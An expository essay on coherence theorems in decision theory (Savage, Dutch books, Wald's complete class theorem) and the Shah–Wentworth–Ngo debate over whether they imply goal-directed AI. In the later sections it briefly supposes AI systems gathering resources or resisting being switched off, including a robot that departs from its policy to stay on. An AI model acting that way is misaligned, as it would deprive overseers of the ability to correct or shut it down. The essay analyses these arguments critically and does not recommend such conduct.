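The uniqueness of P depends on this requirement too. Suppose an agent scores bets by adding half the utility of the money it gets if it rains to half the utility of the money it gets if it stays dry. Its choices fit a belief that rain has a probability of 1/2. They also fit a belief that rain has a probability of 1/3, if the agent cares twice as much about money when it rains, because the weights for rain (1/3 × 2) and dry weather (2/3 × 1) are then equal. Savage's theorem singles out 1/2 because it allows only utilities that don't depend on the state, so the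 bets alone don't show that the agent really believes 1/2.

### Bolker-Jeffrey and Cox

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced acts, states and outcomes with propositions. In his theory, an agent ranks propositions, including those about what it will do, by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. He assumed a complete and transitive ranking of a set of propositions, each of which can be divided into more specific ones without end. One of his axioms is that "A or B" ranks between A and B when the two can't both be true. Another allows comparisons of probability. Suppose A and B are equally welcome, and C is a third possibility with a different value. If "A or C" and "B or C" are also equally welcome, then A and B are equally likely, so the same must hold for any other such C. Bolker also assumed a continuity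 condition.

The conclusion is that some probability function P and desirability function V fit the ranking, with

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

for any A and B that can't both be true. Suppose a friend's arrival on Friday has probability 0.1 and desirability 8, and their arrival on Saturday has probability 0.3 and desirability 4. Then the news that they will arrive on one of those two days has desirability (0.8 + 1.2) / 0.4 = 5. Jeffrey's agent never has to consider wet walks on dry days, but its preferences tell us less about its beliefs, because several different probability functions usually fit the same ranking.

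Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, is about plausibility rather than preferences. Cox assumed that a single real number measures how plausible one statement is given another. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B is given A. Given some conditions on smoothness and a rich enough supply of statements, he concluded that we can rescale these numbers so that they obey the laws of probability. The assumption of a single number resembles completeness, since any two real numbers can be compared. But an agent could satisfy all of Cox's conditions and still have circular preferences or no preferences.

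### Dominance and mechanism

Dominated strategies, trades and losses do not appear in any of these four theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern rankings of lotteries, and connecting them with money pumps requires a separate argument that violating an axiom leads to losses.

Savage, however, introduced P2 and P3 with an example of reasoning by dominance. A businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that, given P1, each of the two postulates is equivalent to a dominance condition. The condition for P3 applies when the states can be divided into finitely many events on each of which the acts f and g each give a fixed outcome. If f's outcome is at least as good as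 g's on every event, then f is at least as good as g, and if it is also strictly better on some event that isn't null, then f is strictly better.

So Savage's theorem does contain a kind of dominance, but among its assumptions, and it applies to single acts, whereas a strategy may cover many decisions. It also isn't enough to produce the conclusion. Consider an agent that scores a gamble by taking the average of its expected payoff in dollars and its worst possible payoff. If we improve a gamble on any event with positive probability, the expected payoff rises and the worst payoff doesn't fall, so the agent always respects the condition above. But here are its scores for Allais's gambles:

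- L₁: (2,409 + 0) / 2 = 1,204.5
- L₂: (2,400 + 2,400) / 2 = 2,400
- L₃: (825 + 0) / 2 = 412.5
- L₄: (816 + 0) / 2 = 408

The agent prefers L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄, so it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. Its preferences are still complete and transitive, and it never picks a dominated gamble when choosing once. This doesn't settle whether a series of offers could leave it with a dominated gamble.

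Like Robert's price per life, the utility function in these theorems need not appear anywhere in the agent's workings. Suppose we build the gardener a program that chooses between tickets without averaging utilities. It stores the number 10 for a greenhouse, about 5.01 for a shed and 1 for nothing, raises each number to the power of its probability, and multiplies the results. A 50% chance of a shed scores 5.01^0.5, or about 2.24. A 40% chance of a greenhouse scores 10^0.4, or about 2.51, so the program picks the greenhouse ticket. It will always agree with a program that maximises expected utility, because the stored numbers are 10 to the power of her utilities. Her utility of 0.7 for a shed isn't stored anywhere in the first program, but both programs are "representable as" maximising the same expected utility.

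### Dominated acts that Savage's agent doesn't mind

In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post about joint work with Jingni Yang, Shuo Li argues that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still be indifferent between an act and one that is strictly better in every state. If S is countably infinite, meaning that we can list the states as first, second, third and so on, then no preferences satisfy both P1 to P7 and *strict dominance*. Strict dominance requires the agent to prefer f to g whenever f is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout some event that isn't null. The result assumes that outcomes form a continuous range, like sums of money, and that every set of states counts as an event.

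*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) describes a "uniform" probability over the positive whole numbers. Even numbers have probability 1/2 and multiples of seven have probability 1/7, but each number has probability 0. Savage's postulates have a similar consequence for any countable set of states S. They imply that we can split any event of positive probability into smaller events of positive probability. A single state can't be split, so each must have probability 0.

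Now suppose act g pays $1 whatever the number is, and act f pays $1 + 1/n if the number is n. So f pays $2 on 1, $1.50 on 2, and more than $1 on every number. An agent that values money in proportion to its amount is still indifferent between f and g. The first 1,000 numbers together have probability 0, so what f adds there doesn't affect its value. On every other number f adds less than a tenth of a cent, so the whole improvement is worth at most a tenth of a cent. We can make this bound as small as we like by setting aside more numbers, such as the first million or the first billion, so the improvement is worth exactly zero. The same argument works for other utility functions if we replace $1 with a sum at which utility doesn't jump as the payoff rises slightly.

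This is possible because Savage's probabilities are only *finitely additive*. The probability that one of finitely many incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities, but this needn't hold for infinitely many. Here the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to 0, although one of the numbers is certain to come up.

If S is uncountable, Li also needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption from set theory that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms. With it, he argues that some event of positive probability always divides into countably many null pieces, which can then replace the individual numbers.

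Much of this was known. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, gave an example in which an agent satisfying Savage's axioms will swap an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. Li presents the new theorem as stronger because it covers every probability function that Savage's postulates allow, whereas Wakker and Stinchcombe gave particular examples. But Stinchcombe remarks in a footnote that his example, which has a countable state space, works with any non-atomic, finitely additive probability. Li's main addition is therefore the more general treatment of uncountable state spaces.

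Stinchcombe calls f's advantage over g "not very much dominance", because for any amount you name, however small, f is almost certain to beat g by less. He considers a related example from Ernest Adams more serious. Suppose an agent gives each number n a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so that these probabilities add up to only 1/2. For each n, we offer it a bet that pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars whatever happens but costs 80 cents if n comes up. Every bet has a positive expected value, so the agent wants each one. If it takes them all, it collects 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, for a total of 50 cents. But some number must come up and cost it 80 cents, so it is certain to lose 30 cents overall. This agent violates P6, because single states have positive probability, but Stinchcombe notes that a similar money pump works even when they don't. Both versions require the agent to accept infinitely many bets.

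Li doesn't call the new result a money pump, and says that whether anyone could exploit the indifference depends on further assumptions. One is the agent's choice rule. Wakker's agent can lose because it is willing to swap whenever it is indifferent, but a more cautious agent could refuse.

The problem goes away if probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that they also add up over infinite lists of incompatible events, and if only some sets of states count as events. Li agreed with this when a reader of his post asked about it. Suppose f is strictly better than g throughout an event of positive probability. We can divide that event according to whether f's advantage in utility is more than 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. If all these pieces had probability 0, the whole event would too. So at least one piece has positive probability, and on that piece f is better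 by more than some fixed amount, which gives f a higher expected utility.

The repair doesn't work on a countable state space if each state counts as an event and P6 still holds, because every state would have probability 0, and so would S. It needs a state space like the set of points on a circle where a spinner can stop, and an extra condition on preferences. Abdellaoui and Wakker's condition concerns a shrinking series of events with no state common to them all. If an act is better than some bad outcome, it must also be better than a bet that gives a prize on a late enough event in the series and the bad outcome otherwise.

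Some sets of states then have no probability, so the agent can't rank every function from states to outcomes. Li considers this a real loss, arguing that an artificial general intelligence should by definition be able to evaluate all acts. But Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, explains that Savage let every set of states be an event only to keep the presentation simple, and that Savage's results hold for suitable smaller collections of events. Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, finds Savage's reason for not requiring countable additivity inconclusive.

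There are other ways to avoid this result. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a similar result as conditional, and lists an explicit dominance axiom and restrictions on acts, outcomes or states among the things that would block it. Wakker had already shown that strict dominance holds for acts with finitely many outcomes. If payments come in whole cents, for instance, f pays exactly $1 on almost every number, so it is no longer better than g everywhere. Li's argument for keeping every act is also hard to apply to an actual computer. A program can only evaluate acts with finite descriptions, and an infinite state space allows far more acts than there are finite descriptions.

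## Theorems about avoiding dominated choices, and what counts as a loss

Savage's theorem needs several assumptions besides its dominance condition. Dutch book theorems and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem rely more directly on the idea that an agent shouldn't defeat itself. Both derive probabilities, starting from a scale of gains and losses in money or utility, and what counts as self-defeating depends on that scale.

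### Dutch books

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and an agent has a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in rain. A Dutch book argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents. If the agent's credence in no rain is also 0.6, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same example with two credences of 0.51, where the agent loses 2 cents. If both credences are 0.4, the bookmaker instead buys both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collects $1.

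Credences can also fail to add up in other ways. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.6 in "rain or snow", on a day when it can't both rain and snow. The bookmaker sells the agent the combined ticket for 60 cents and buys the two separate tickets from the agent for 50 cents in total. The payouts cancel out whatever the weather, so the agent loses 10 cents.

According to the *Dutch book theorem*, if an agent's credences break the laws of probability, some finite set of bets at its own prices will lose it money whatever happens. The converse is that if its credences obey those laws, no such set exists. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the converse is easy to show by considering expectations. By the agent's probabilities, each bet at the agent's prices has an expected value of zero, so any finite set of them does too, whereas a set that lost money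 in every case would have a negative expected value.

The theorem applies only if the agent takes each bet at its price regardless of the bets it already holds. An agent that looked at both rain tickets together would see that it was paying $1.20 for $1, and could decline the second one.

The agent also has to value money linearly. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has $1,000, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and its credence in rain is exactly 1/2. It will pay at most about $382 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if it rains, but it won't sell such a ticket for less than about $618. Its prices for a ticket on no rain are the same. If we read the buying prices as credences, we get 0.38 for rain and 0.38 for no rain, although nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs. Small stakes fix this problem, because the agent's buying and selling prices for a $1 ticket are within a small fraction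 of a cent of each other.

Even when stakes are small, an agent may have no single price for a bet. Suppose it buys a $1 ticket on rain or a $1 ticket against rain for 40 cents or less, sells either for 60 cents or more, and otherwise refuses to trade. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets gets at most 80 cents and has to pay out $1. One who buys both pays at least $1.20 to collect $1. So nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent, but no single credence in rain describes it. Economists call some agents like this *ambiguity-averse*, meaning they dislike gambles with unknown odds. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, cite a 1992 result by Dow and da Costa Werlang that such an agent might stay out of a market over a wide range of prices. Assuming that an agent will bet either way at one price therefore excludes some agents that are not open to a Dutch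 book.

A Dutch book is a more extreme failure than a dominated choice. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0 in rain and 1 in no rain. These credences obey the laws of probability, so the agent is safe from Dutch books. But it will give away a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and get nothing in return. Keeping the ticket would leave it $1 better off if it rains and no worse off if it stays dry. To rule out such trades, the agent must also give every state a positive probability.

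Even then, the theorem is only about the agent's beliefs. Someone with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain may still pay to travel in a circle between three cities. The theorem assumes that the agent prefers more money to less, but it doesn't restrict the agent's other preferences.

There is a separate Dutch book argument about how credences should change. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that tonight's forecast will predict rain, and a 0.4 chance that it will predict rain and be right. Its credence in rain, given a forecast of rain, is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But it plans to move only to 0.6 if it hears that forecast. A bookmaker who knows this can make three trades:

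1. Sell the agent a $1 ticket on rain for 80 cents, with a full refund if the forecast doesn't predict rain.
2. Sell it, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the forecast predicts rain.
3. If the forecast does predict rain, buy the first ticket back for 60 cents.

If the forecast predicts rain, the agent loses 20 cents on the first ticket and gains 10 on the second. If it doesn't, the agent gets its 80 cents back and loses the 10 it paid for the second ticket. Either way, it is 10 cents poorer. The trick works only if the bookmaker knows the agent's plan in advance. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that bets based on an agent's revised credences can't form a Dutch book as long as those credences are probabilities, however the agent arrived at them.

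### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald was a statistician, and his theorem is about rules for acting on observations. Consider a farmer who can harvest today, for a crop worth 6 units of utility, or wait a week, for a crop worth 10 if the week is dry and 0 if there is a storm. He first hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. He has four rules to choose from, leaving aside chance:

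| Rule | Worth if there is a storm | Worth if it is dry | Best if the probability of a storm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always harvest today | 6 | 6 | 8/11 or more |
| Follow the forecast | 4.8 | 9.2 | from 1/7 to 8/11 |
| Always wait | 0 | 10 | 1/7 or less |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 1.2 | 6.8 | never |

Each worth is an average over what the forecast might say. For example, if there will be a storm, following the forecast leads to a harvest today with probability 0.8, so it is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. Doing the opposite of the forecast is dominated, because following the forecast is worth more in both kinds of weather. None of the other three rules is dominated, and each is best for some range of probabilities of a storm.

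The theorem says that this is no accident. Suppose there are finitely many states and finitely many pure rules, every act has a given utility in every state, and the agent may also choose between rules at random. Write w₁, w₂, …, wₖ for a rule's expected utility in each of the k states. Then:

- If no rule dominates a given rule, there are probabilities p₁, …, pₖ for which the given rule has the highest possible value of p₁w₁ + … + pₖwₖ.
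- If a rule has the highest possible value of that sum for some probabilities that are all positive, no rule dominates it.

The probabilities an agent assigns to the states before observing anything are called its *prior*. A rule that is best for some prior is a *Bayes* rule. Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under some weak conditions, for any rule that isn't Bayes, there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well in every state.

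The second half of the theorem is easy to prove. A dominating rule would be worth more in at least one state and no less in the others, so its weighted sum would be higher if every state has positive probability.

The theorem covers learning too. Suppose the farmer starts with a probability of 1/2 for a storm. If a storm is forecast, he raises it to 0.8, so waiting is worth only 2 and he harvests. If dry weather is forecast, he lowers it to 0.2, so waiting is worth 8 and he waits. Updating in the standard way therefore leads him to follow the forecast, which is also the best rule for a prior of 1/2. However, the theorem compares whole rules before the forecast arrives, so it doesn't show that an agent will still want to carry out its rule afterwards.

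### Reading probabilities off a picture

*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a geometrical proof of the first half of the theorem in terms of losses. The same proof in terms of utilities goes as follows for the farmer.

We can plot each rule as a point, with its worth in a storm on the horizontal axis and its worth in dry weather on the vertical axis. If the farmer picks between two rules by tossing a coin, which may be biased, the result lies on the straight line between their points. Randomising therefore fills in the region between the four points and gives a *convex* set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. We can also add every point that is worse than some point in the set without changing which rules are undominated.

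An undominated rule must lie on the edge of this larger set, since otherwise some available rule would be slightly better in both states. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. For following the forecast, one such line is

½ × (worth in a storm) + ½ × (worth if dry) = 7

Always harvesting scores 6 on the left-hand side, always waiting scores 5, and doing the opposite scores 4, so they all lie below the line. The two coefficients form the line's *normal vector*, an arrow at right angles to the line that points away from the set. Neither coefficient can be negative. If the first one were, moving left from the rule's point, which makes things worse in a storm, would raise the sum and take us over the line. But the points to the left belong to the larger set, and none of that set is over the line. We can then scale the coefficients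 to add up to 1 and read them as probabilities.

This is Wentworth's favourite example of a result that is easy to prove. He interprets a larger component of the normal vector for a state as the agent optimising relatively harder for the worlds where that state holds. The point for following the forecast is a corner of the set, so we can tilt the line there without cutting into the set. A farmer who follows the forecast is therefore consistent with any probability of a storm between 1/7 and 8/11.

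That range also depends on how we compare utilities across states. If we double every number in the storm column, the same rules are dominated, but following the forecast is now best for probabilities between 1/13 and 4/7. Savage's probabilities depend on the same kind of comparison.

Economists use the same picture with people in place of states. An arrangement is *Pareto optimal* when no other available one makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The normal vector gives the weight of each person's utility. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that if the set is convex and includes its edges, every Pareto optimum maximises a weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights, though some weights may have to be zero.

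Suppose an agent can set a dial to any angle t between 0 and 90 degrees, and each setting is worth cos t in the first state and sin t in the second. Setting the dial to 0 gives (1, 0). No other setting is as good in the first state, so nothing dominates it. But turning the dial slightly loses almost nothing in the first state and gains much more in the second. If the second state has any positive probability, some small turn raises the expected value. So (1, 0) is a best choice only for an agent that gives the second state a probability of zero. Such an agent would be indifferent between (1, 0) and (1, −5), even though (1, −5) is dominated.

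This can't happen with finitely many pure rules, because the set then has flat sides and corners and we can always tilt the line a little. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, quote a theorem to this effect from a textbook by Blackwell and Girshick. If there are finitely many states and the available rules are all the mixtures of finitely many pure rules, each undominated rule maximises expected utility for some prior that is positive everywhere. Conversely, any rule that maximises expected utility for such a prior is undominated.

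With infinitely many states or rules, the link between dominance and priors is weaker. Duanmu and colleagues explain that without strong conditions on continuity and on the closure of the set of rules, an undominated rule may not be best for any ordinary prior. They restore the link by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent with the dial could give the second state an infinitesimal probability. If it then turned the dial by any ordinary angle, it would lose an ordinary amount in the first state and gain only an infinitesimal amount in the second. Che and colleagues instead maximise in rounds, with later rounds breaking ties left by earlier ones. For the dial, the first round would count only the first state, which already settles the choice.

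### What the coin toss contributes

The theorem would be false without randomisation. Suppose the farmer is also offered three contracts and has to pick one:

- The first is worth 4 in a storm and 0 in dry weather.
- The second is worth 0 in a storm and 4 in dry weather.
- The third is worth 1 in either.

Neither of the first two contracts dominates the third, since each is worse in one state. Yet no prior makes the third contract best. If the probability of a storm is p, the first is worth 4p and the second 4(1 − p). At least one of these is always 2 or more, while the third is worth 1. So a farmer who signs the third contract isn't maximising expected utility, even though he hasn't chosen a dominated option from the list.

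But if he tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two, his expected utility is 2 in both a storm and dry weather. The coin toss dominates the third contract and is a best choice if p = 1/2.

This works only if he already agrees that an even chance of 4 and 0 is worth 2. Suppose the numbers were millions of dollars instead of utilities. Many people would prefer a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $4 million or nothing, so they wouldn't see the coin toss as an improvement in either state. To apply Wald's theorem to them, we need a utility scale on which gambles with known odds are worth their average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides one, but only for agents that satisfy its four axioms, including completeness and independence. Anyone who cites the complete class theorem as a reason to accept expected utility should therefore say that it assumes expected utility for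 known odds. The theorem adds probabilities for the states whose odds the agent doesn't know.

It also concerns what the agent chooses, which can tell us less than we might expect about what the agent prefers. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that don't fit expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. This is true even of someone who follows *maximin*, the policy of making the worst state as good as possible. A maximin farmer would toss the coin, because its worst state is worth 2, whereas the worst state of either contract in the toss is worth 0. An expected-utility maximiser with p = 1/2 might also toss it, but would be indifferent between tossing it and signing the first contract, whereas the maximin farmer strictly prefers the coin.

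Greinecker and Kuzmics find something similar for the ambiguity-averse investor who refuses to trade over a range of prices. If the investor has to use *limit orders*, which set in advance the prices at which to buy or sell, all of its investment behaviour looks like that of an expected-utility maximiser. A limit order is a rule for acting on an observation, the price, so choosing one is the kind of problem that Wald studied.

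The prior may also differ from one problem to the next. In the harvest problem, the maximin farmer always harvests today, which is worth 6 in either state. Harvesting today is best only if the probability of a storm is at least 8/11, but tossing the coin was best only if that probability was exactly 1/2. No single prior fits both choices, even though neither is dominated in its own problem.

If the utilities from the contract and the harvest add up, the farmer gets 8 in each state. Signing the first contract and following the forecast would have given him 4 + 4.8 = 8.8 in a storm and 0 + 9.2 = 9.2 in dry weather, so his two choices together are dominated. To get one set of probabilities for everything an agent does, we have to apply the theorem to all its decisions at once, and the agent has to avoid dominated combinations as well as dominated choices.

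### What a loss is measured in

The scale used to measure loss can determine whether a rule is dominated. Polson and Zantedeschi consider a forecaster who estimates the chance of rain as the fraction of past days on which it rained. After ten dry days, this forecaster gives rain a probability of 0. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so if it then rains, the loss is infinite. If the true chance of rain is neither 0 nor 1, there is always some chance of a run of identical days followed by a change, so the expected loss is infinite too.

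A second forecaster adds half a day to the count of rainy days and one day to the total. After ten dry days, it gives rain a probability of 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. Its expected loss is always finite, so it dominates the first forecaster. But this argument shows dominance only if the penalty for being wrong has no upper limit.

In statistics, whoever sets the problem chooses the loss, but for an agent in the world, somebody has to work out what counts as one. In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth argued that coherence theorems implicitly take some resource as given, such as money, and that their content comes from this. On his summary, a system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some model of the world or throws resources away. We infer its other preferences from how it uses those resources, so if it uses them up to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. He offered this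 as an answer to people who say that any behaviour maximises something. They are right if we may invent the objective afterwards, but not every system uses money or energy efficiently.

The agent needn't want the resource for its own sake, as long as it can exchange the resource for something it does care about. Suppose Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, Robert, spends $1.2 million on a machine that saves two lives, and turns down two projects that would each have saved one life for $400,000. He could have saved the same number of people and kept $400,000. He doesn't care about money as such, but that $400,000 might have saved somebody else.

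Wentworth's other example is biological cells. Cells presumably use energy and other scarce materials efficiently, so he expects the theorems to yield predictions about a bacterium searching for food. He thinks the predictions might be wrong, but that this would also teach us something about the bacterium or the pressures that shaped it.

Someone has to decide what energy is for before judging whether it is wasted. Brown fat cells in mammals burn fuel and release the energy as heat. An observer who expected the energy to go into growth or movement would think it was wasted, but the heat keeps the animal warm.

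Shah accepted much of this. He agreed that coherence theorems tell us something about an AI system if we assume that there are resources, that the system has no preferences about how they are used, and that it has preferences about other things they can affect. He objected to leaving these assumptions out. He thought at least one talk on the subject had slipped in the assumption about resources without defending it, and that this misled people, himself included, into thinking that simple axioms implied AI risk. He was about 98% confident that no other coherence theorem would change his mind.

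Shah and Wentworth ended up with similar views. Shah agreed that what counts as a limited resource will often be obvious for a particular system, such as a bacterium, but he was criticising arguments whose only premise about a system is that it is intelligent. Wentworth called this a fair answer. He had already said in his review that the theorems don't show that suitable resources exist, although he thought the usefulness of resources for almost any goal was a strong argument that they do, at least for agents with a large effect on the world.

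Agreeing on a resource may not be enough, because a powerful agent might produce enormous amounts of every resource we could name and then use them inefficiently. Wentworth himself raised this worry in 2024. If one agent generates 1,000 units of energy and wastes 900 of them, it still has twice as much left as a rival that generates 50 and wastes none. Its strategy is dominated, because it could get more of whatever it wants from the same energy, yet it may well be the more powerful of the two. Wentworth expected powerful agents to be approximately efficient at best, and he knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent. He thought this was because nobody had done the work yet, and he and Lorell were trying out some possible versions.

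## What the preferences are about: states, histories and how finely outcomes are divided

To tell whether an agent is wasting a resource, we first have to decide which outcomes the agent ranks. The outcomes could be states of the world at a moment or whole histories, and we can divide either as finely as we like. With some of these choices, the conclusion of the theorems is compatible with any behaviour.

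### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Rohin Shah described a recipe for finding a utility function that fits any agent. A *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does after each possible history. For a history h and an action a, Shah sets:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's total utility is the sum of these scores over time. The agent scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so no other policy can achieve a higher total.

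The recipe needs a small change if the agent's run can end. Suppose a robot's policy leads someone to switch it off after two steps, so it scores 2 in total. If the robot departed from its policy at the second step, it might stay on and score 1 at each of the next hundred steps. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction noticed this problem. Giving the agent nothing from its first departure onwards solves it, because the robot that departs at the second step then scores only 1.

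Adding chance makes no difference. The gambler in Yudkowsky's example wastes two cents by flipping a switch before a coin toss and flipping it back after heads. Under Shah's function, each flip of the switch scores 1, so the gambler gets the highest possible total however the coin lands.

So if outcomes are histories, we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Neither seems to have a goal, yet both maximise expected utility. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent will gather resources or resist being switched off.

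The twitching robot Shah had in mind was a random number generator connected to some motors. If it breaks down and stops moving, stopping is what it does after that history, so stopping scores 1. One reader worried that even a twitching robot could be dangerous, since it might seize resources to keep twitching. That would be true of a robot *trying* to twitch as much as possible, but Shah's robot isn't trying to do anything.

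The construction doesn't show that advanced AI systems will lack goals. Shah thinks people are likely to build systems that have goals, but his reasons are facts about people and how they build machines. The construction also doesn't show that every utility function fits every agent. If Robert, the hospital administrator, cares only about the number of lives he saves, we can rule out many ways of spending his budget.

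Shah also suggested imagining a world without chance, which an AI system could predict perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too. But with no lotteries to compare, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require only a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Transitivity means that a system that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, and it would be very surprising if we could deduce from this that the system will take over the world.

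He recommends thinking of a utility function as a compact description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a ranked list of ten replaces 45 separate answers. With lotteries over those outcomes, ten numbers determine infinitely many comparisons. Shah's function over histories isn't compact, because writing it down means writing down the whole policy.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this argument is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals. Another critic objected that training would eliminate any preference for running in circles. Someone replied that the case for dangerous AI then consists of a reason to think the agent will care about how the world turns out and an account of what follows if it does. A coherence theorem doesn't provide that reason, though training might.

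### World-states and world-trajectories

Richard Ngo thought Shah was broadly right, but that the issue was more complicated. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about an agent's preferences at one moment, over outcomes of which only one will ever happen. To apply them to a series of observed choices, we need a further definition. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo considered two:

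- *Preferences over world-states.* An outcome is a snapshot of the universe at an instant. Behaviour is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always chose the action with the highest expected utility.
- *Preferences over world-trajectories.* An outcome is the whole course of the universe from beginning to end. Behaviour is coherent if some utility function over these courses makes every choice the best one available.

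In the definition that uses states, the utility of being in a state s includes what the agent can do next:

V(s) = r(s) + the highest expected V(next state) that any action offers

Here r(s) is the fixed value of the state itself. This is a *Bellman equation*, which researchers also use to train AI systems by reward.

If outcomes are trajectories, the traveller who pays $50 a ride to go in a circle is acting coherently, because they give more utility to trajectories that include the round trip. Airline passengers often pay to end up where they started, and AI Impacts points out that they wouldn't be worried to learn that the airline had money-pumped them.

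If outcomes are states, and a state is just the city the traveller is in, the trip is a mistake. Suppose each day in a city has a fixed value and the traveller can stay put for free. At least one of the three cities is worth at least as much per day as each of the others, so leaving it costs $50 and gains nothing. The traveller leaves all three, so no set of values makes every leg worthwhile.

Yudkowsky uses this trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky must have states in mind. But no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to be about states. Ngo knew of no compelling argument that advanced agents would care about states rather than trajectories, and he thought the state-based definition excluded many sensible goals.

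If you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years, the state of the world at any one time isn't enough to determine whether you have succeeded. In the final year there may be no record of whether anyone read the book 600 years earlier, or the records may be false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish. The musician wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that most people care about trajectories to some extent, because they care about what they do as well as what results from it. A limit on the time or resources an AI system may use for a task isn't about individual states either.

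We could try to include the past in the state by adding a ledger that records each year's readers. But an agent that cares only about what the ledger says in the final year can ignore readers for centuries and then forge the entries. If nobody could tamper with the ledger, the agent would behave as if it cared about the whole thousand years. We would then have given it preferences over trajectories and described them as preferences over states.

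Ngo's other objection is that exactly the same state never occurs twice. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip. If these details make it a different state, the traveller never went in a circle. We can't leave memories out of the description of a state, because they are sometimes the reason for a trip. For example, someone might visit an unpleasant place to learn something useful and then come home.

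People usually ignore details such as what an agent remembers. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence that your preferences are incoherent, even though the second time you remember refusing. But no theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. To get a nontrivial claim, we have to sort states by the features people consider important and exclude goals that extend over time. Ngo thought the standard arguments no longer applied under those restrictions, and that it would be better to give up formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, although he stood by the essay's overall argument.

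### Maurice and the mountains

Philosophers were discussing this problem long before AI researchers took it up. After making his own argument, Shah read a paper by the philosopher James Dreier and found that it had basically all the same technical content. Much of the philosophical debate is about John Broome's example of a man named Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering.

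Maurice's preferences form a cycle, although his reasons make some sense. The usual way to defend transitivity is to divide staying at home into two outcomes. His ranking is then:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

This is called *reindividuating* the outcomes. It removes the cycle, but it can remove any other cycle too. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. Herb seems irrational, but he can use the same defence as Maurice, and if we accept it, transitivity no longer rules out any preferences.

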